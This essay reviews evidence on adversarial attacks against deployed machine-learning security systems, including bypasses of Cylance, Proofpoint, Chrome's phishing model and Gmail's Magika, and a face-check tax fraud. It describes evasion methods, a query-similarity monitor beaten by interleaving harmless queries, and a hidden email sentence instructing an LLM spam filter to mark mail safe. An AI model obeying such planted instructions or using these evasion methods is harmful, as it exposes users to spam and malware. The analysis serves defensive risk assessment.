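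The count covers only four conferences and ended in 2021, so it can't be generalized to the whole field or to current research. It still shows why published success rates are a poor guide to a bank's risk. Most of these rates were measured on models that a bank would not use, with data that a thief would not supply, and they leave out most of what the attack would cost. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that the individual papers are still sound.

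### What practitioners report

Surveys reach companies that never publish their logs, and Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies about attacks on machine learning. Most participants didn't know how to respond to such attacks, and poisoning worried them most. In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues interviewed developers and found that most did not understand the subject well enough to secure their models, although a third felt insecure about it. The same year, Grosse and colleagues asked a larger group about defending against attacks and found that the prevailing attitude was "Why do so?"

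Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that practitioners treat these threats as a low priority. That could mean either that attacks are rare or that companies don't know about them. Berlin at Sophos had considered adversarial attacks and judged other attacks more urgent. But when a developer has never thought about adversarial attacks, her lack of concern is not evidence that her model is safe. The surveys suggest that many more practitioners have never thought about them than have weighed them as Berlin did.

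Practitioners' stated worries may also influence what researchers study. Among the 88 conference papers, the share on poisoning rose in 2021 while the share on evasion fell. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that the survey by Kumar and colleagues caused this shift. If so, more papers on poisoning don't necessarily mean that criminals are doing more of it.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) report an anonymous 43-question survey of 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data. They asked who could reach each part of a system rather than relying on opinions about danger. For example, they asked whether an outsider could alter the training data, submit inputs, or see the outputs. They then compared the answers with the access required for six common types of attack, including evasion and poisoning.

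They found that some real systems met the requirements for each of the six attacks. But researchers often overestimated what attackers could do, especially how many queries they could make and how much of the training data they could change. Companies generally either let outsiders submit inputs and see the results, or gave them no access at all. An attacker who needs thousands of outputs from a model might therefore get them from one company and get none from another.

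Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company where an attacker can reach only 1% of the training data, and note that most published poisoning attacks need more. But the dictionary attack on SpamBayes did serious damage with 1%. The damage depends on how much influence the data have on the model, as well as how much data there is.

The sample may not represent companies in general because the researchers recruited volunteers through personal contacts, social media and online groups for AI workers, including one devoted to security. Participants came from many industries and each described a single project, so the results can't give a separate estimate for banks or email providers. The results also cover only what outsiders could do, not what anyone has tried.

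The questionnaire included questions about whether participants had encountered an attack and how likely they thought they were to notice one. The share who report an attack depends on both how many were attacked and how many of those noticed. If 10% of companies suffer an attack in a year and half of them notice, a survey will find 5%, even if everyone answers honestly.

The wording of such a question also affects the answers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe asking security staff whether they test their systems against "adversarial attacks", and getting the reply, "Are there attacks that are not adversarial?" Researchers use the term for inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses, but to a bank's fraud team, anyone who uses a stolen card is an adversary. Two banks with identical experiences could therefore give opposite answers, unless the survey asked about something specific, such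 as payments that a thief changed and resubmitted after a refusal.

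## Case reports: products bypassed by researchers and frauds committed by criminals

A case report describes a particular attack on a particular system, so it avoids the ambiguity of survey answers. Two well-known collections are MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by an American non-profit, and the AI Incident Database, which gathers published reports of AI failures. Both include demonstrations that harmed nobody. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) note in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that ATLAS covers both attacks found in the wild and the work of red teams, who attack a system to test it. The AI Incident Database includes a report of researchers bypassing an antivirus product.

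A careful reader can often tell researchers' exercises from criminals' attacks. For example, PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces an ATLAS record, labels the case an "exercise". But anyone who only counts entries will count exercises as attacks.

### Spam scores in email headers

In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its spam scores into the header of each message it checked. An outsider could sometimes read them, because some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages to the sender with the scores still attached. The researchers sent many emails, collected the scores and trained a surrogate model on them. They then used the surrogate to write emails that scored better on the real filter. They learned far more from the scores than Lowd and Meek's attacker could learn from seeing only whether each message got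 through.

MITRE added the weakness to the public list of software vulnerabilities in March 2020 as *CVE-2019-20634*. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said that it did not use the leaked score directly to block spam and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. The vast majority of its customers also used a newer engine that adjusts its scores for each recipient.

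Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for nonexistent addresses before it could bounce, and said they could also remove the scores from the headers. Both remedies require only changes to settings, not a new model. The company's reassurances are plausible, but it had an interest in giving them and did not say how many customers relied on the older engine alone.

### Harmless text in malicious files

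In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber showed that they could get malicious programs past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry. The product used a list of trusted software to reduce false alarms. The researchers worked out which text it associated with trusted software and added that text to malicious files. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that the researchers had rediscovered the good-word attack on spam filters, which Lowd and Meek had described 14 years earlier.

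The added text worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Ashkenazy said the analysis, attack and blog post took about a week altogether. He and Zini published without warning the company because they did not regard the bypass as a software vulnerability.

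BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that the bypass was universal, saying it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. Both sides could be right, because the researchers measured whether the model's score changed enough to avoid detection, and other defences might still stop a program that the model passed.

BlackBerry added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The last change follows the same principle as *Strategic Classification*, which gives little weight to features that people can change easily. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, quotes BlackBerry's account of all three changes in its note on the case. It expected the update to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder, but saw no easy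 solution to the general weakness. BlackBerry then asked an outside laboratory, SE Labs, to test the new version, as the company describes in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019).

### Phishing pages that Chrome approved

Google Chrome looks for phishing pages by checking the address against a list, adding up features such as the page's words, and having a neural network judge a small picture of the page. The network gives separate scores for 18 kinds of phishing page, which are probably imitations of popular sites such as Netflix. The network runs on the user's computer, so anyone who installs Chrome receives a copy of it.

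In 2023, Miao, Feng and colleagues extracted the network and calculated small changes to the appearance of phishing pages (*A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*). The network recognised all 135 of the real phishing pages they started with, and none of them after the changes. Altering a page took just under 11 minutes on average on an ordinary computer. For 20 of the pages, they also had to defeat the model that adds up features, which they did by adding invisible innocent words.

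The researchers asked 23 computer science students to look for altered areas on a mix of changed and unchanged pages. The students correctly pointed out an alteration in 34% of their answers about changed pages, but they also reported an alteration in 33% of their answers about unchanged pages, so the changes were hard to see. The experiment did not test whether people would trust the pages enough to enter a password.

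Miao and colleagues kept the altered pages private by running them on their own server in a modified version of Chromium, the open-source software that Chrome is based on. The experiment therefore shows that the picture model was weak, but it does not show how long such a page would last on the public internet, where Google could add its address to the list.

The researchers also tried two defences. When they retrained the network on 50 of the altered pages, it recognised the other 85. When they smoothed the pictures instead, without retraining, it recognised 92 of the 135. These results are promising but incomplete, because the researchers had calculated the alterations against the original network, and an attacker could recalculate them against the defended one. The tests also contained only phishing pages, so they did not measure how often the network would flag legitimate ones.

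### A misdirected attachment in Gmail

Gmail receives too many attachments to run its most thorough malware scanners on all of them. It first looks for signs of known malware, then uses a model called Magika to identify the file type and sends the file to a suitable scanner. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for another type of file can get the PDF sent to a scanner that is not designed for PDFs.

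*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports an attack on Magika, a model Google used in Gmail. Google gave permission for the test, and several of the researchers worked there. Google had also published the version Gmail was using, so the researchers could calculate their changes on an exact copy. The model reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Across seven common file types, changing 13 of those bytes misled the model about 90% of the time without damaging the file's format.

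That figure measures Magika's errors, not malware delivered to users. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the complete system by sending a malicious PDF to their own account. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and they removed ".pdf" from its name because Gmail would otherwise have sent it to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. The file arrived and opened normally on one operating system, but other recipients might not be able to open a file with no extension. One delivery shows that the attack was possible, but it is not enough to estimate a success rate.

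Retraining Magika from a different random starting point reduced the success rate of ten-byte attacks built with one surrogate model from 90% to 35%. Attackers could raise it again by training more surrogates and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Adversarial training protected the model against small changes, but training it to withstand 15 changed bytes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%.

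Google adopted another defence, which scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. The scrambling uses only one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally has at least ten, because more rounds would hide the patterns that the model needs. A well-equipped attacker without the key had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

This kind of secrecy is easier to justify than hiding how a whole system works, because an operator whose key leaks can train a new model with a different key. But changing 50 bytes is not hard. The researchers acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort, since an attacker can alter any number of them in a part of the file that nobody sees. The attack was also unusually easy only because Google had published the exact model it used.

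### The Shanghai tax invoices

The clearest crime among these cases is a tax fraud in Shanghai. Eykholt and colleagues write that in 2018 two people used a deepfake app to turn high-quality photographs into moving faces, then used a modified phone to send these to a face check in place of the camera's picture. This gave them false identities for a shell company, which issued fake tax invoices. The check seems to have allowed unlimited attempts, so they could keep trying until a face passed.

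Raff and colleagues, citing Olson (2021), say that the criminals sent invoices to the government and obtained $77 million. The two accounts describe different frauds. When a company buys a false invoice to claim expenses it never had, the seller earns only a fee. If $77 million was the face value of the invoices and buyers paid 5% of it, the sellers would have made $3.85 million. The $77 million figure is therefore an unreliable measure of the criminals' gains. Neither account describes what the tax authority changed afterwards.

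Eykholt and colleagues call this a real case of evasion but "more of a brute-force attack", since nobody needed to calculate how the model worked. Raff and colleagues argue that fingerprints, or a digital key issued in person, would have made the fraud much harder. They are probably right, but organisations adopt remote face checks for convenience, and registering people in person would remove much of it.

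### What a conviction or a suspicious email can prove

Banks and lenders that accept customers online can face the same kind of fraud. But a conviction for taking out a loan in someone else's name does not by itself show that a model failed. Suppose a man borrows money with a stolen identity card. He might have fooled the lender's face check with an artificial video, hired someone who resembled the card's owner, or found a lender that never checked faces. He would be guilty of fraud in each case, so a court may have no reason to establish how the software scored the face.

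A spam filter built on a large language model may follow instructions in an email as if they came from its operator. A spammer could therefore add a sentence, invisible to the recipient, that tells the filter to classify the message as safe. Unlike a good-word attack, which is meant to outweigh the evidence of spam, this instruction is meant to make the filter ignore it.

A sentence hidden in an email that gives instructions to a spam filter is strong evidence that the sender tried to fool the filter, because an ordinary sender has little reason to hide such instructions. It is only weak evidence that the attempt worked, since the recipient's provider might not use a language model, or the email might have got through because it came from a reputable address. The filter's operator could check by running the email through the filter again without the hidden sentence. If the filter still delivers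 it, the sentence made no difference.

### How many "real-world" attacks were real

Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had presented as real or practical attacks, most of them from ATLAS. They asked whether anyone would have a reason to carry out the attack, whether an easier method existed, and whether ordinary security would have prevented it.

| Case | Who acted | Main objection |
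|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers | No confirmed criminal use |
| Proofpoint email filter | Researchers | Other parts of the filter still worked |
| Exposed data of a face-recognition company | Researchers who found the leak | No confirmed criminal use |
| Copying a translation service | Academics | Building a new service would make more sense |
| Printed pattern on a hat to defeat face recognition | Academics | The pattern attracts attention |
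| Sound that fools a voice check | Academics | It needs controlled conditions, and ordinary checks would stop it |
| Google search results appearing in Bing | Google accused Microsoft, which denied it | None |
| Chinese tax invoices | Criminals | Ordinary checks would have made it much harder |

Only the tax fraud is clearly a crime, but the list can't show how rare crimes are, because Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied only on human effort. That criterion would exclude simple tricks such as the blurred logos that analysts found in a phishing detector's logs.

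The objection that no plausible attacker exists does not apply to Cylance, because criminals want to get malware past antivirus products and the researchers needed only a week to do it. Raff and colleagues themselves conclude that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies, since anyone could buy the product and study it at home. The same applies to Chrome's picture model, though phishers who can succeed by blurring a logo may not bother to calculate adversarial changes.

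Raff and colleagues' point about easier methods is stronger for Gmail. They note that malware authors can already buy or download tools that disguise a program's contents. The Gmail demonstration began with a PDF that popular scanners had missed, so an attacker who used the same method would need to start with malware that was already fairly well disguised.

Ordinary security helps when attackers have to send their attempts to the operator. Eykholt and colleagues simulated this with an image classifier. An attacker who could see the model's scores always succeeded, using about 72 queries on average. When they added a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if it was too similar to one of them, the attacker succeeded in only 13 of 100 trials. But if the attacker sent enough harmless images between attempts, the earlier attempts were no longer among those 50,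 and the attack succeeded almost every time.

A monitor would not have helped Cylance, Chrome or Gmail, because the researchers could work on their own copies of the models. In the Proofpoint case, the researchers could see the filter's scores. Someone with a stolen card usually has neither a copy of the bank's model nor access to its scores, so these four bypasses are weak evidence of how easily a thief could defeat a card-fraud detector.

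Raff and colleagues are least convincing on poisoning, which they call unrealistic for attackers without full knowledge of the model. Spammers had already tried it on Gmail with their false "not spam" reports. The main remedy that Raff and colleagues propose is to attach a digital signature to each training example, so that the operator can detect any later change to the data or its label. This would not have stopped the spammers, because the labels they supplied were false from the start.

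### When a more robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues also argue that a model designed to resist attacks often costs more than it saves, because it makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Their calculation assumes that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on everything else. If all errors cost the same, the operator breaks even when

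z = p × A

where A is the normal model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p here is the share of inputs that are attacks. If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that some errors cost more than others. A lender that mistakenly approves an ordinary borrower may recover some of the money, but a criminal who gets a loan may have moved the money abroad. If an error on an attack costs ten times as much as any other error, the same calculation allows the robust model's accuracy to fall to about 86.3%.

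The calculation treats false alarms and missed frauds alike, which is a serious weakness for card payments. For a bank with 100,000 payments a day, 200 of them fraudulent, losing one percentage point of accuracy could mean refusing 1,000 more genuine customers, or five for every fraud, caught or missed. The bank needs to assess the two kinds of error separately.

Raff and colleagues make an exception to their advice for banks, governments and companies that supply models to others. They recommend that these organisations assess their models for such attacks and strengthen those most at risk. They also expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option as other defences improve.

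### Which cases become public

Researchers are more likely to publish a successful attack than a failed one. Suppose 100 teams test security products and 20 succeed. If 15 of the successful teams publish but only four of the 80 unsuccessful teams do, 79% of the published tests will report success, although only 20% of all the tests succeeded. The four product tests described here all succeeded, as one would expect even if most products resisted most attempts.

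Companies, by contrast, may fix a bypass they discover without telling anyone, since an announcement could worry customers and help other attackers. BlackBerry had little choice but to respond publicly because Skylight Cyber had already published its findings. Companies that respond also influence how serious a case appears, as BlackBerry did by rejecting the word "universal" and Proofpoint did by giving its own severity rating.

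Court cases over-represent criminals who commit fraud many times. If each fraudulent invoice has a 1% chance of leading to an arrest, someone who issues ten has about a 10% chance of being arrested, while someone who issues 500 is almost certain to be. A thief who fools a model a few times and then stops will rarely appear in any record.

An operator can avoid some of these biases by checking a random sample of its own model's decisions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If investigators thoroughly check 300 randomly chosen loan approvals and find no deception, the share of all approvals that involve deception is unlikely to exceed 1%. The method works less well for card payments. At 200 frauds per 100,000 payments, a random sample of 300 would probably contain no fraud. Even a check of several thousand might find no fraud in which the thief had altered the payment to fool the model.
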